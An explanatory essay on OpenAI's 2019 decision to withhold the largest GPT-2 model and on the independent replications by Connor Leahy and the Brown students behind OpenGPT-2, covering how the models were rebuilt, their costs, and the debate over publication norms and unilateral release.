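# Independent replications of GPT-2 in 2019 and the limits of one lab's decision to withhold a model

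## What OpenAI withheld in 2019 and what it published

GPT-2 is a family of language models, programs that continue a piece of text, made by the research company OpenAI. The company announced it on 14 February 2019 in a blog post, *Better language models and their implications*. The largest model has about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It could write a page or more of fairly coherent English on many subjects, though it usually needed a few tries. In the post, OpenAI explained that it was withholding this model because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It published a much smaller model instead and withheld the largest one for another nine months.

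Before the nine months were up, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, had trained a model of the same size and decided not to publish it, and two master's students at Brown University had built and published their own. Neither project broke any rule, because OpenAI's decision was unilateral withholding, in which a developer chooses not to release a model it has built but binds nobody else. How long such a decision keeps a model from the public depends on what others need to build it, and OpenAI had already published a good part of that.

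### Running a model and rebuilding one

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and a small separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into them. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. To generate text, the computer picks one of the more probable tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again.

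The calculation is a very long series of multiplications and additions. Its layout is the model's architecture, and the parameters are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. Before training, the parameters are random and the predictions are worthless. During training, the model is given real text, called the training data. Its prediction at each point is compared with the token that actually follows, and every parameter is adjusted slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. After many billions of tokens, the parameters have reached useful values, which are the model's weights. The training compute is the amount of calculation this process takes, and a model of GPT-2's size required a large bank of specialised chips.

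Running the model requires only the weights, the tokenizer and code for the architecture. At four bytes per parameter, the weights of the largest GPT-2 fill about six gigabytes, so making another copy takes roughly one download. Miles Brundage, then on OpenAI's policy team, said in a podcast interview on the day of the announcement that a trained system is easy to copy and that this affects how a lab should release it (80,000 Hours, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*). Easy copying also means that a lab cannot take a release back.

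*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, which draws on interviews with OpenAI staff and other researchers, reduces a trained model to code, data and compute. Rebuilding GPT-2 without its weights requires all three. Replication here means training a new model from scratch to match an existing one in size, method or measured performance. A match in one respect does not guarantee a match in the others, so a copy with the right number of parameters can still predict text badly.

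The usual measure of performance is perplexity. For a test text of N words it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in twenty would score exactly 20, as if it were guessing evenly among 20 options. Lower is better. Scores only compare on the same test text, since some texts are harder to predict than others. The largest GPT-2 scored 17.48 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and 35.76 on Penn Treebank, a collection of news text, as Radford, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), OpenAI's technical paper on the model.

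### Four models and four release dates

GPT-2 came in four sizes. In the February paper, "GPT-2" referred only to the largest, which is one reason accounts of the same day differ on whether OpenAI withheld GPT-2 or released it.

| Public from | Parameters, corrected | Parameters, as first reported | Layers | Width | Perplexity on WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | 124 million | 117 million | 12 | 768 | 37.50 |
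| May 2019 | 355 million | 345 million | 24 | 1,024 | 26.37 |
| 20 August 2019 | 774 million | 762 million | 36 | 1,280 | 22.05 |
| 5 November 2019 | 1,558 million | 1,542 million | 48 | 1,600 | 17.48 |

Layers are successive rounds of the calculation, and width is how many numbers stand for each token as it passes through them.

The two columns of parameter counts differ because OpenAI miscounted. OpenAI acknowledged the error in a note in its code repository and warned readers that they might have seen the small model called 117M and the medium one 345M. The counts for the larger models also changed, from 762 and 1,542 million in the February paper to 774 and 1,558 million in OpenAI's August post. In sources from 2019, "the 345M model" is therefore the one now listed at 355 million.

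A careful reader could have caught the error using the published table. A layer of width *d* has about 12*d*² parameters, and the model also stores *d* numbers for each of its 50,257 tokens and each of the 1,024 positions in its input. The smallest model has 12 layers of width 768, so its layers hold 12 × 12 × 768², or about 85 million, parameters. The tokens and positions add 39 million, for a total of 124 million. The paper made the withheld model's size and architecture clear.

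In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months; it did not announce the four steps. It introduced the term "staged release" in its May update to the original post, meaning the publication of a family of models from smallest to largest over time, with study of their effects between steps. In May the company also began sharing the two larger models, which it was still withholding from the general public, with selected partners in AI and security research. By August it had four academic partners, including Cornell University and the University of Texas at Austin.

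Other developers had released larger language models by the time OpenAI reached the last step of its staged release. OpenAI acknowledged this in its November post and explained that it had kept to the plan so that the field would have a test case of a staged release carried through to the end.

### A recipe with gaps

In its February post, OpenAI said it was withholding the dataset, the training code and the weights of every model except the smallest. Everything else someone would want to rebuild GPT-2 was public, at least in outline.

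OpenAI did not release its dataset, WebText, but Radford and colleagues described how they had made it. They collected every outbound link on the discussion site Reddit that had earned at least three "karma" (roughly, votes from other users), which gave them 45 million links. They used the votes as a substitute for human editors. They extracted the text with two tools, Dragnet and Newspaper, dropped links created after December 2017, and removed Wikipedia because many test sets draw on it. After removing duplicates and doing "some heuristic based cleaning", they had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

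The paper does not set out the cleaning rules, and in February there was no list of the pages either. Someone who repeated the collection would therefore get a similar dataset but not the same one. OpenAI released some of the missing information over the following months. It published a sample of WebText in May, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company's own report on the episode, pointed readers to a list of WebText's 1,000 most common sources.

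On the architecture there was little left to guess. GPT-2 uses the Transformer, a design that Google researchers had published in 2017, and follows OpenAI's own GPT model of 2018 with a handful of changes. Radford and colleagues listed them:

- They moved one normalisation step and added another.
- They shrank certain starting values according to the depth of the network.
- They enlarged the vocabulary.
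- They doubled the length of text the model could take in, from 512 tokens to 1,024.

OpenAI's announcement described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. OpenAI did not mention any secret technique that it needed to protect.

The code repository contained the smallest model, including its weights, and the code for generating text from it. OpenAI released all of this under the MIT Licence, which lets anyone copy and modify software, and added a request to use GPT-2 responsibly, which Shevlane doubts was enforceable. The code for the smallest model also describes the largest, which differs only in a few settings printed in the paper. Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI's release was "basically 80% of what you need". Replicators still had to write the code that reads in the data and trains the model.

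The more awkward gaps were in the training details. Radford and colleagues gave the batch size (512 stretches of text per adjustment) but not the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. They wrote only that they had tuned it by hand for each model. A rate that is too high can ruin a training run and one that is too low wastes it, so anyone rebuilding the model without the figure has to experiment, which is expensive at this size. Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, a reference page from a company that hosts AI models, states that OpenAI trained the larger model on 256 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips but disclosed neither how long the training took nor its exact details.

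These omissions made replication slower and less certain, but still feasible. Anyone rebuilding the model could check their code against the published small model and compare their results with the paper's scores for all four sizes on ten benchmark measures. They could measure any shortfall this way, though they couldn't always explain it. Shevlane puts the price of the computing at $25,000 to $50,000, too much for most hobbyists paying their own way, but affordable for nearly all companies and well-funded university groups.

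### OpenAI's reasons and its forecast

OpenAI said it was worried about malicious use, such as misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and spam and phishing. It also wanted to set a precedent while the stakes were still fairly low. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. A senior member of the company told Shevlane that withholding was important partly as "a symbolic thing".

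Labs had withheld models before, but Brundage argued in the 80,000 Hours interview that OpenAI's decision was new because it was explicitly based on concerns about misuse and announced publicly. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers suspected a bid for publicity and resented the damage to scientific openness, while people in AI policy mostly approved. Shevlane quotes one researcher who wrote "So it's dangerous now" on Twitter after pointing out that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on WikiText-103 by 0.8 points of perplexity.

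That jibe is a bit unfair, because OpenAI was never worried about perplexity on Wikipedia articles. But it is relevant to replication, because a model that goes only slightly beyond the published state of the art is easier for anyone who has read the same papers to reproduce.

OpenAI's motives for withholding GPT-2 are still disputed. In March 2025 Brundage, who had left the company, accused it of "rewriting history" about the launch (Nolan, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, 2025). The wording of OpenAI's 2019 text is not in dispute, and it includes a forecast.

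OpenAI acknowledged that "some researchers have the technical capacity to reproduce and open source our results", but claimed that its strategy would limit the initial set of organisations that might choose to do so and give the AI community more time to discuss the implications. The strategy depended on few others being able to publish early, and on the delay being long enough to be useful.

OpenAI gave no estimate of how likely other labs were to develop and publish similar systems, or how soon, and it seems not to have had one. Solaiman and colleagues later acknowledged that they had been unsure of both before the announcement. In January 2019, OpenAI staff had read a Google blog post about a related architecture, Transformer-XL, which mentioned "generating realistic, long articles" as an exciting application, and they took it as a sign that others were close behind. An assistant professor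 at New York University told the press that one person working alone, with enough computing power, could reproduce the results "within a month or two".

In *OpenGPT-2*, their account of the copy they published, the Brown students Gokaslan and Cohen (2019) argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to replicate and on replication requiring a high degree of specialised knowledge. OpenAI had not gone quite that far, since it conceded from the start that some people had the skill, but its claim about timing does depend on something similar. If many people can replicate the model, it is unlikely that all of them will hold back. A single unilateral release, in which one party publishes what others have chosen to withhold, would then end the delay. The forecast was also about organisations, whereas Leahy was a student working alone during a semester break.

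The natural way to judge OpenAI's bet on withholding GPT-2 is by the time to first public equivalent, which runs from a model's announcement until anyone can obtain a model of comparable performance from any source. For the largest GPT-2, that time was at most 264 days, because OpenAI then released the model itself. It was shorter if an earlier copy performed comparably.

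## Connor Leahy's copy and his decision not to publish it

On 6 June 2019, sixteen weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Connor Leahy wrote that he had trained a model the same size as the largest GPT-2 and would put its weights online on 1 July. He was an undergraduate in computer science at the Technical University of Munich whose only funding was his parents' support. He called the release off a week later.

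By then he knew that his copy matched GPT-2 in size but performed far worse. When he announced it, he had thought the two were roughly equal. If he had been right and had kept to his date, the first public equivalent would have appeared 137 days after OpenAI announced GPT-2, about half the 264 days OpenAI took to release the model itself.

### How an undergraduate trained a model of that size

Leahy had taught himself machine learning in his spare time. He had never used a Transformer or one of Google's TPU chips, and he remembered almost nothing of TensorFlow, the Google software library he would need for both. Leahy (2019), in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, estimated that the project took him around 200 hours, most of them in April and May in a university computer lab. He guessed that this was rather high for such a project, because he had so much to learn on the way. (Michaël Trazzi, who defended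 Leahy in a forum comment some years later, put the work at about two weeks. That would mean 100 hours a week, so Leahy's own figure is the better one.)

Leahy spent some of those hours on problems that had little to do with language models. According to Google's documentation, a program could combine several separate TPUs by passing their names as a list. Leahy got his code working on one TPU, but it crashed when he tried it on two. After hours of looking for his own mistake, he read the library's source code and found that Google had never written the feature. The workaround was to use a TPU pod, a large bank of the chips with fast connections between them, which a program can treat as one machine.

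Pods are expensive to rent, but Leahy got his through the TensorFlow Research Cloud, a Google programme that gave researchers free use of TPUs. In a later interview, Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, he described the programme as a way to give academics access to the chips. Leahy did have an academic project, a system for recognising features in images of neurons, which he was building at the Max Planck Institute of Psychiatry. But he wrote that Google's team had required no rigorous qualifications or formal application. Whenever he ran short of computing power he mentioned it to them, and to his surprise they usually gave him what he asked for. They once gave him a pod with 256 cores, and another time a newer one with 512. The newer pod was "preemptible", meaning Google could take it back at any moment, so his training run of about a week had interruptions.

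Leahy spent €600 to €800 of his own money on building the dataset, testing the code and running experiments. The computing time he was lent was worth many times that. In a January 2026 note reposted by the programmer Simon Willison, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimated that OpenAI's original run used 32 TPU v3 units for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. A unit has eight cores, so this agrees with the 256 cores that Hugging Face reports. Leahy had twice as many cores for about as long, which would be about $86,000 at the same price. The actual value was lower because his machines were interruptible, and those rent at a discount.

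OpenAI had expected the skill and resources needed to copy GPT-2 to limit who could do it. Leahy learned enough to train a poor copy in about two months, and Google supplied the computing power. Google had no part in OpenAI's decision, and Leahy's remark that he could "only hope" Google's team was happy with the result suggests they had not known what he was building. The length of OpenAI's delay therefore depended partly on how Google lent out its chips.

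### Where the copy departed from OpenAI's method

Leahy followed OpenAI's paper as closely as he could and listed the places where he had departed from it or had to guess.

| Part of the method | OpenAI | Leahy |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Adam, as Leahy assumed | Adafactor |
| Links from Reddit | None after December 2017 | Newer links |
| Tools for extracting text | Dragnet and Newspaper | Newspaper only |
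| Feeding documents to the model | Not explained | Joined end to end with a marker between them |
| Length of documents | No stated preference | At least 512 tokens, 70% of the time |
| Learning-rate schedule and dropout | Not published | Guessed |

The optimiser is the rule for adjusting the parameters after each wrong prediction. Adam, the usual choice, stores two extra numbers for every parameter, a running average of the recent corrections and another of their squares. At four bytes per number, a model of this size needs about 19 gigabytes for the parameters and these averages, but one core of a TPU v3 has only 16 gigabytes of memory. Leahy could not make the model fit with Adam even at half the usual precision, and wrote that he had no idea how OpenAI had managed it. Adafactor needs much less memory because it stores only one extra number per row and one per column of each table of parameters.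 A table of 1,600 by 6,400 therefore needs 8,000 extra numbers, compared with about 20 million for Adam.

Leahy himself chose to favour long documents and called this "artistic freedom". He had to guess the dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it relies less on memorising. He also saw little reason to set aside part of his data for testing, which caused trouble later because a model scores misleadingly well on text it was trained on.

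In an *Addendum* of 13 June, Leahy admitted that the scores he had first published were unreliable. He had let training and test data mix, and had used measures whose mathematics he did not understand. Even the sample texts came from a version of the model about halfway through training. He had as much hardware as OpenAI and code close to the paper, so he had assumed that his model matched GPT-2. Then he "got cold feet" about the model and rushed the announcement. OpenAI helped him measure the model properly, and it did far worse than GPT-2 on all three tests they compared. Leahy now thought it less dangerous as a text generator than even the smallest GPT-2, which had been public since February.

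Leahy believed he had found the faults in his copy and that they were easy to fix, but he decided not to try for the time being. He also worried that someone could continue training from his weights and save a good part of the cost of a stronger model. The worry is reasonable, though nobody seems to have tested how much starting from a badly trained model would save.

### The plan to publish

According to the dates on his author page, Leahy posted both the technical account and a much longer essay, "GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker", on 6 June. He wrote that he would release the model "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". CSET describes the plan as deliberate defiance, but the essay's tone was milder. Leahy opened it by saying that he might be wrong about any of it, asked for arguments that would prove him wrong, and gave an email address for them.

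The essay ran to about 11,000 words, much of it about trust in what people read online. Leahy argued that this kind of technology might push society to deal with misinformation properly. He doubted that software for detecting machine-written text would spare people the effort, because someone who relies on a detector has only moved their trust from their own judgement to a machine. If he is right, people will have to become warier readers whether or not OpenAI withholds one model, and there is a case for letting them start early.

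Leahy and OpenAI agreed that the public had to adapt to a world in which it is prudent to be more mistrustful of text, but they disagreed about whether early access or a delay would help. Solaiman and colleagues hoped that OpenAI's staged release would give people time to adapt. Neither side had much evidence. Leahy's view has the advantage that people rarely prepare for something they have not encountered, but by June the public could already try the two smaller GPT-2 models. It is hard to see how much more the largest one would have taught them.

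Before anyone tried to dissuade him from publishing, Leahy had already released his training code, instructions for building the dataset, and two smaller models. One of the models, which he named PrettyBig, was slightly larger than the biggest GPT-2 that OpenAI had released at that point. The only decision he opened to debate was whether to release the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

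### The two conversations

OpenAI contacted Leahy almost immediately. He spent about an hour talking to Jack Clark, who led its policy work, and to Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, two of the researchers behind GPT-2. He found them respectful and learned that the company had debated the decision far more than its blog post suggested. Clark told him about possible dangers of the model and a little about how governments and intelligence agencies work. Leahy had a lot to think about afterward, but he still wasn't convinced he should hold the model back.

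He then talked to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that studies the risks of very advanced AI. The conversation changed his mind. On 13 June, seven days after the first essay, he posted "The Hacker Learns to Trust" and announced that he would not release the model. He still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2 itself, but Shlegeris had given him a reason to hold back that did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous.

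In 2021, Leahy gave OpenAI more of the credit, recalling in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 033* that he had heard the argument about future models from the company. Trazzi's account and the 2019 essay both credit people from MIRI, who warned of a "bad precedent". The essay is the better evidence on who persuaded Leahy, since he wrote it within days. But his later memory has some basis, because OpenAI's February announcement had already said that the AI community would eventually need to tackle publication norms, whether or not this decision was right. Leahy could have read that before he trained his copy. Shlegeris was probably more persuasive because he applied the point to Leahy's own choice: publishing the copy would itself affect which norms took hold.

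### The argument from precedent

Put as a chain of premises, the reasoning in Leahy's second essay runs roughly like this:

1. Someone will eventually build an AI model that is truly dangerous to release.
2. Researchers need accepted safety norms before that happens.
3. Such norms form through practice on cases that turn out to be harmless.
4. Someone who overrides a colleague's caution today, even mistaken caution, weakens those norms.

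It follows that Leahy should not publish, even if GPT-2 is harmless. This conclusion also doesn't depend on the quality of his copy, which is why he could write in the addendum that the copy's strength did not affect his main arguments.

Leahy has kept to his premise that a dangerous model will come. In the Open Source Initiative interview, he repeated that someone will at some point create a system whose dangers go well beyond spam, though he could not say who or what it would be. The difficulty is that this prediction has no date. In a 2024 essay about GPT-2, quoted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), Clark, who had by then moved to the AI company Anthropic, compared forecasting AI to trading in financial markets, where people can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of timing it correctly. Because Leahy's premise has no deadline, false alarms don't disprove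 it. But a norm set in 2019 is only useful if it is still in force when the dangerous model arrives, and a longer wait gives people more chances to abandon it.

Norms have to exist before the first bad release, because published weights cannot be recalled. Leahy added that careers and market share can depend on being first, and that people under that pressure will not stop to invent rules. His own case supports him, because the field had no settled answer about what someone in his position ought to do, and he had to work one out in public in a few days.

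People can agree that rules are necessary and still disagree about what they should require. The 2019 article *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, in the online AI magazine The Gradient, argued that suppressing access suits only certain types of dangerous technology, and that withholding GPT-2 was therefore unnecessary for safety and bad for research. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, challenged the common assumption that access to AI is good in itself, and questioned comparisons with Photoshop, which had also made fakery easier. If the first article is right, the field needed a rule for identifying which technologies to restrict, rather than a habit of deferring to whoever is most worried.

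**Harmless cases build norms.** This argument is the shakiest of the four. Its appeal is that mistakes do little harm while the models are weak, so researchers can practise. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, an industry body to which OpenAI belonged, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had been "a useful experiment". He said that debating it had exposed many subtle questions about when and how to publish risky research. Solaiman and colleagues reported that the makers of Grover, another text generator, had released it in steps.

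But false alarms can discredit the people who raise them. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academic language researchers had reacted mostly badly, dismissing the model as nothing special and the withholding as a bid for publicity. People who reached that conclusion will be harder to persuade next time. Leahy seems to have seen the problem, because he asked researchers not to penalise one another for safety concerns that "turn out to be wrong". Such restraint would fix the problem, but it is a lot to ask, and in 2019 much of the field was doing the opposite. Practising on harmless models builds a norm only among people who already have some patience with caution.

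Publishing a model that another lab has withheld plausibly makes labs less willing to be cautious again. A lab that delays a release faces ridicule and loses credit. If an outsider publishes the same thing a few months later, the delay has achieved nothing, and the lab's managers will remember that when they next have to decide. Leahy wanted it to become normal to delay a release for further checks, so that researchers could ask for more time without fearing for their reputations.

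Deference also has drawbacks, especially when the cautious party shows little of its reasoning. The digital-rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had published only a bullet-point list of general risks, without a rigorous assessment. Outsiders therefore could not study those risks or look for ways to reduce them, and EFF wanted academics to have the full model. Leahy got some reassurance from his private call with OpenAI, but other people could not check what he had heard. If researchers defer on those terms, they may set a precedent that a lab's word is enough. Vanya Cohen, one of the two Brown students who later published a copy, objected on different grounds. He told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were among the best tools for identifying machine-written text.

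When Cohen and his colleague released their model in August, they knew that OpenAI was still withholding its largest one, as they wrote in *OpenGPT-2*. Leahy's example, set about ten weeks earlier, did not stop them. This does not refute him, since one refusal could hardly have created a norm on its own, but it does show how little a replicator's restraint achieves while others remain free to publish. His argument is a good reason to hear a cautious lab out and wait a while before publishing, but it is much less help in deciding how long to wait or what the lab should have to show in return.

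### The dispute over Leahy's conduct

Leahy's reversal set off a long discussion on LessWrong, a forum where people debate reasoning and the risks of AI. The member who started it was delighted that Leahy, who could have overturned OpenAI's decision alone, had chosen to explain himself and listen. The member saw this as the way to avoid the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for an act to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning people can carry it out. The member had formed most of this opinion while believing that the copy was as good as the original, and corrected the post after learning that it was not.

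One commenter thought that because the copy was weak, releasing it would have endangered nobody, so the decision to withhold it was purely symbolic. Leahy largely agreed. In a comment under his own essay, he called the decision "mostly symbolic", a signal of cooperation in good faith. He wrote that someone would succeed one day, and that cooperation should be the default before they did. He also said that when he discovered the copy was weak, he had at first felt he might as well publish it, apologise and move on, since most of the safety concerns were gone.

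If that is accurate, Leahy did not hold the model back simply because it had failed. But he is the only witness, and he had an obvious interest in the answer. The criticism that his decision was symbolic is also weaker than it sounds, because his argument was about precedent, and a symbolic act can set a precedent if other people see it. Still, Leahy withheld a weak model that he no longer thought dangerous, so the case provides little evidence of what he or anyone else would do with a strong one.

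The same commenter suspected that status had played a part. Leahy had written that he had a depressive and paranoid streak, and that he had expected people either to ignore him or to attack him. Instead, well-known researchers took him seriously, and he gave way. The commenter guessed that if anonymous strangers had made the same arguments abusively, Leahy would have published out of spite. Embarrassment may also have played a part, because he had written at length about the importance of a model that turned out not to work, and refusing to release it on principle was more dignified than releasing it. Leahy could have been influenced by these things without being aware of it.

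The member who had started the discussion replied that the three people from OpenAI had the most status in the story, and that an hour of their friendly attention had not changed Leahy's mind. Leahy had also promised to read every message, whoever sent it, and had answered many rude ones seriously. His reasons for reversing were good and not obvious. The commenter then narrowed the claim, saying that respectful treatment had not by itself changed Leahy's mind, but that he would not have changed it otherwise.

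That narrower claim is believable, and nobody really rebutted it. The OpenAI call is decent evidence against the cruder claim that Leahy gave way to whoever flattered him. But it doesn't rule out embarrassment as a motive, because he learned how weak his model was in the same week as the two conversations. Even his defender conceded that a weak copy made publishing less attractive to someone who cared about his reputation, so Leahy might well have made the same decision whether he was moved by status or by argument. His motives don't affect whether the argument is sound, but they matter for predicting what the next replicator will do, since someone a lab treats with contempt may decide differently.

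A second critic objected to how Leahy had begun. The cooperative course, in this critic's view, was to email OpenAI privately and offer to talk, and to go public only if a few days passed without an answer. Leahy had instead issued a public ultimatum with a date on it. The discussion went back and forth over several points:

- **Whether OpenAI would have answered.** Leahy's defender thought a student could reasonably expect a large organisation to ignore him. The critic replied that nobody could be sure enough of that to skip the email.
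- **Whether a private approach would have worked.** OpenAI did not persuade Leahy. Shlegeris did, and he confirmed that he would not have talked to Leahy if the plan had not been public. The critic called this hindsight, because Leahy could not have known in advance who would turn up.
- **Whether norms need an audience.** Several replies made the point that visible restraint helps to establish a norm, and that someone who changes sides in public may bring silent readers along. The critic answered that Leahy could have settled the matter privately and published his reasoning afterwards. Planning to win people over by first opposing OpenAI and then switching would be deceptive, the critic added, but withdrew that word when someone compared Leahy's openness to a scientist registering a study before running it.

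The two nearly agreed by the end. Leahy's defender asked whether a week's private notice followed by a public essay would have been acceptable, and the critic said that was close to what they would have done. The critic was probably right about the likelihood of a reply. OpenAI contacted Leahy as soon as it heard of his plan, and Solaiman and colleagues write that the company had been in contact with the makers of similar models since February. Emailing OpenAI would have delayed him by a few days at most, and he could still have published the essay that brought Shlegeris into the discussion.

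Leahy later came to agree with some of this. In the 2021 interview he said that GPT-2 had probably not been dangerous and that he still disagreed with OpenAI's assessment of it. But he thought the company's staff had held a reasonable security concern, and that he had been the one behaving badly when he tried to shame them for it.

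## OpenGPT-2, the copy that was published

On 20 August 2019, in the post accompanying its 774-million-parameter model, OpenAI wrote that coordination between AI developers was "difficult, but possible". As evidence, it pointed out that nobody had yet publicly released a 1,558-million-parameter language model, although several organisations had built the systems to train one. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students in computer science at Brown University, released a model of that size.

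Anyone could download OpenGPT-2's weights, or generate text in a web browser through Colab, a service that runs code on Google's machines. *OpenGPT-2*, the post announcing the model, reported perplexities similar to the original's on most datasets. If those results were right, the time to first public equivalent for the largest GPT-2 was 189 days. OpenAI released the original 75 days after OpenGPT-2.

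### Rebuilding the dataset

OpenAI had described how it made WebText but kept the text itself, so Gokaslan and Cohen had to make their own version, which they named OpenWebText. They did not start from nothing. Another public project had already written a program for collecting the pages, and they modified it. The work went in this order:

1. They took links from Pushshift, a public archive of Reddit posts, and kept those with more than three upvotes. OpenAI's threshold had been at least three.
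2. They dropped repeated links and links to videos, PDFs and other files unlikely to contain usable text.
3. They removed Wikipedia, as OpenAI had done.
4. They downloaded the remaining pages on several machines in parallel and extracted the text with Newspaper, one of the two tools OpenAI had used.
5. They discarded pages that fastText, a language-recognition program from Facebook, did not classify as English.
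6. They removed near-duplicates.
7. They removed documents of fewer than 128 tokens, which tended to be less coherent.

Near-duplicates are awkward because the same news story can appear on dozens of sites with small changes, and comparing eight million documents in pairs would take about 32 trillion comparisons. Gokaslan and Cohen used locality-sensitive hashing. This technique gives each document a few short fingerprints, computed so that similar documents are likely to share one, and the program then compares only the documents whose fingerprints match. They treated each document as a set of 5-grams, which are overlapping runs of five consecutive units of text, and set the limit for similarity at 0.5. The usual measure of similarity between two such sets, *A* and *B*, is

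$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

or the number of runs the documents have in common divided by the number of different runs in the two together. Two documents with 1,000 runs each score 0.54 if they share 700 of them, which is over the limit, and 0.43 if they share 600, which is not.

The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists the finished corpus at 8,013,769 documents and about 40 gigabytes of text. It was close to WebText in size but differed in content. After the students had built their corpus, OpenAI published a sample of WebText, and the students checked 260,000 documents from it. Some were only 40 tokens long, so OpenAI had kept many short pages of the kind the students had discarded. None was longer than 1,024 tokens, whereas OpenWebText had no upper limit.

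### Another lab's code and Google's chips

Gokaslan and Cohen used the tokenizer OpenAI had published with its small models. They adapted the training code of Grover, a text generator from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Grover writes news articles to fit a given title, author and similar details. The students changed its training objective so that the model would simply predict the next token, as GPT-2 does.

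The Brown students left Grover's hyperparameters, the settings that govern training, almost unchanged. Leahy had guessed at the settings OpenAI kept back, but the students used ones that another lab had already shown to work on a similarly large body of text. Leaving details out of a paper gives a developer little protection once someone else publishes a working method for training a similar model.

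Gokaslan and Cohen put the cost of training the model from scratch with their code at about $50,000. They never paid this themselves, though news reports often gave it as the price of the project. It is their estimate of the value of the cloud computing they got free from the TensorFlow Research Cloud, the Google programme that had also supplied Leahy. At $8 an hour for each TPU unit, the price Karpathy used in his estimate for OpenAI's own run, $50,000 would rent 32 units for about eight days. The students added that the underlying cost was much smaller, and that anyone willing to wait could train the model more cheaply on slower hardware. Their estimate doesn't include their own time or the work of collecting eight million pages.

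Google had now supplied the chips for two copies of a model that OpenAI was trying to withhold. Gokaslan and Cohen stated in their acknowledgements that the company's help was "in no way an endorsement" of their views.

### Whether easy copying makes withholding pointless

Gokaslan and Cohen argued that OpenAI's strategy could work only if GPT-2 was hard to copy. They were two master's students with no experience in language modelling, and they had copied it. They concluded that "an overwhelming number of interested parties" could do the same, and that withholding the model therefore did little to protect the public. They also repeated the argument of Grover's makers that defenders need large models. Solaiman and colleagues replied that releasing a model also enables misuse and that the defences are not impenetrable.

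The claim to be novices is true only in a narrow sense, since the people who copied GPT-2 knew machine learning and were new to one branch of it. About a month after the release, *Replicating GPT-2, the most dangerous NLP model* (2019), an episode of the podcast Data Science at Home, introduced Gokaslan as a computer vision researcher and AI resident at Facebook AI Research. Two more Brown researchers, Ellie Pavlick and Stefanie Tellex, had signed the post with the students. There were probably thousands of people with similar backgrounds in 2019, which is enough for the students' purposes. But Leahy, who had taught himself, was closer to a real novice, and his copy was much worse than the original.

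A bigger gap in the argument is that people who can copy a model may not want to publish it. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 in some form, and by 20 August none of them had released a model of the largest size. If ability were all that mattered, someone would presumably have released one by the spring. The delay ended because two people decided to end it, and they cannot quite treat their own decision as inevitable.

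Gokaslan and Cohen may still have been right that a release like theirs would have happened soon. OpenAI was planning to publish the original model in "a few months", unless its partners' findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model led it to reconsider. If OpenAI would have chosen the same date without the Brown copy, Gokaslan and Cohen made a model of this kind public at most 75 days earlier, and probably less, since other developers released larger models in the meantime. So the release did limited harm, if any. Its benefit was also limited, because researchers who wanted a large model would not have had to wait much longer without it.

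The argument also leaves out that a download is most useful to people who could not have built the model themselves. Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible misusers into three tiers: people with little skill and few resources, people with moderate programming skills who might build a spam tool, for example, and highly skilled groups such as those backed by states. They expected staged release to affect mainly the low and middle tiers. A spammer with moderate skills would have struggled to repeat what Gokaslan and Cohen did, but could open their Colab page. The students' replication showed that withholding the model did not stop the best-equipped people, whom OpenAI had not expected it to affect much. By publishing their copy, they then removed whatever protection withholding gave against everyone else. That protection may have been small, because OpenAI had found little sign that the less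 capable groups were planning anything serious.

The cost of hardware further limited who could copy GPT-2. Without free computing from Google, a replicator needed about $50,000. A company or an organised criminal group could afford that, but few students would spend it on a model that OpenAI intended to give away within months. "An overwhelming number" is therefore too strong. A fair number of people with the right training and contacts could have copied GPT-2, and one published copy was enough to get around OpenAI's decision to withhold it.

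The students' aims were also in some tension. They hoped that others would build on their pretrained model and improve it, but releasing it is useful only if training such a model is a real obstacle. They could fairly answer that it is wasteful for every research group to spend $50,000 on the same thing, even if all of them can. But that expense would then also be a real obstacle for people with worse purposes.

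OpenAI partly conceded the main point. In the November version of their report, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that "security through obscurity", or protecting a system by keeping its workings hidden, was no longer a valid release strategy. OpenAI acknowledged in its post that month that "motivated actors can replicate language models without model release". This concession is narrower than the students' claim, because motivated actors are a much smaller group than everyone who might be interested. OpenAI was also publishing the full model at the time, so it no longer had to defend delaying the release.

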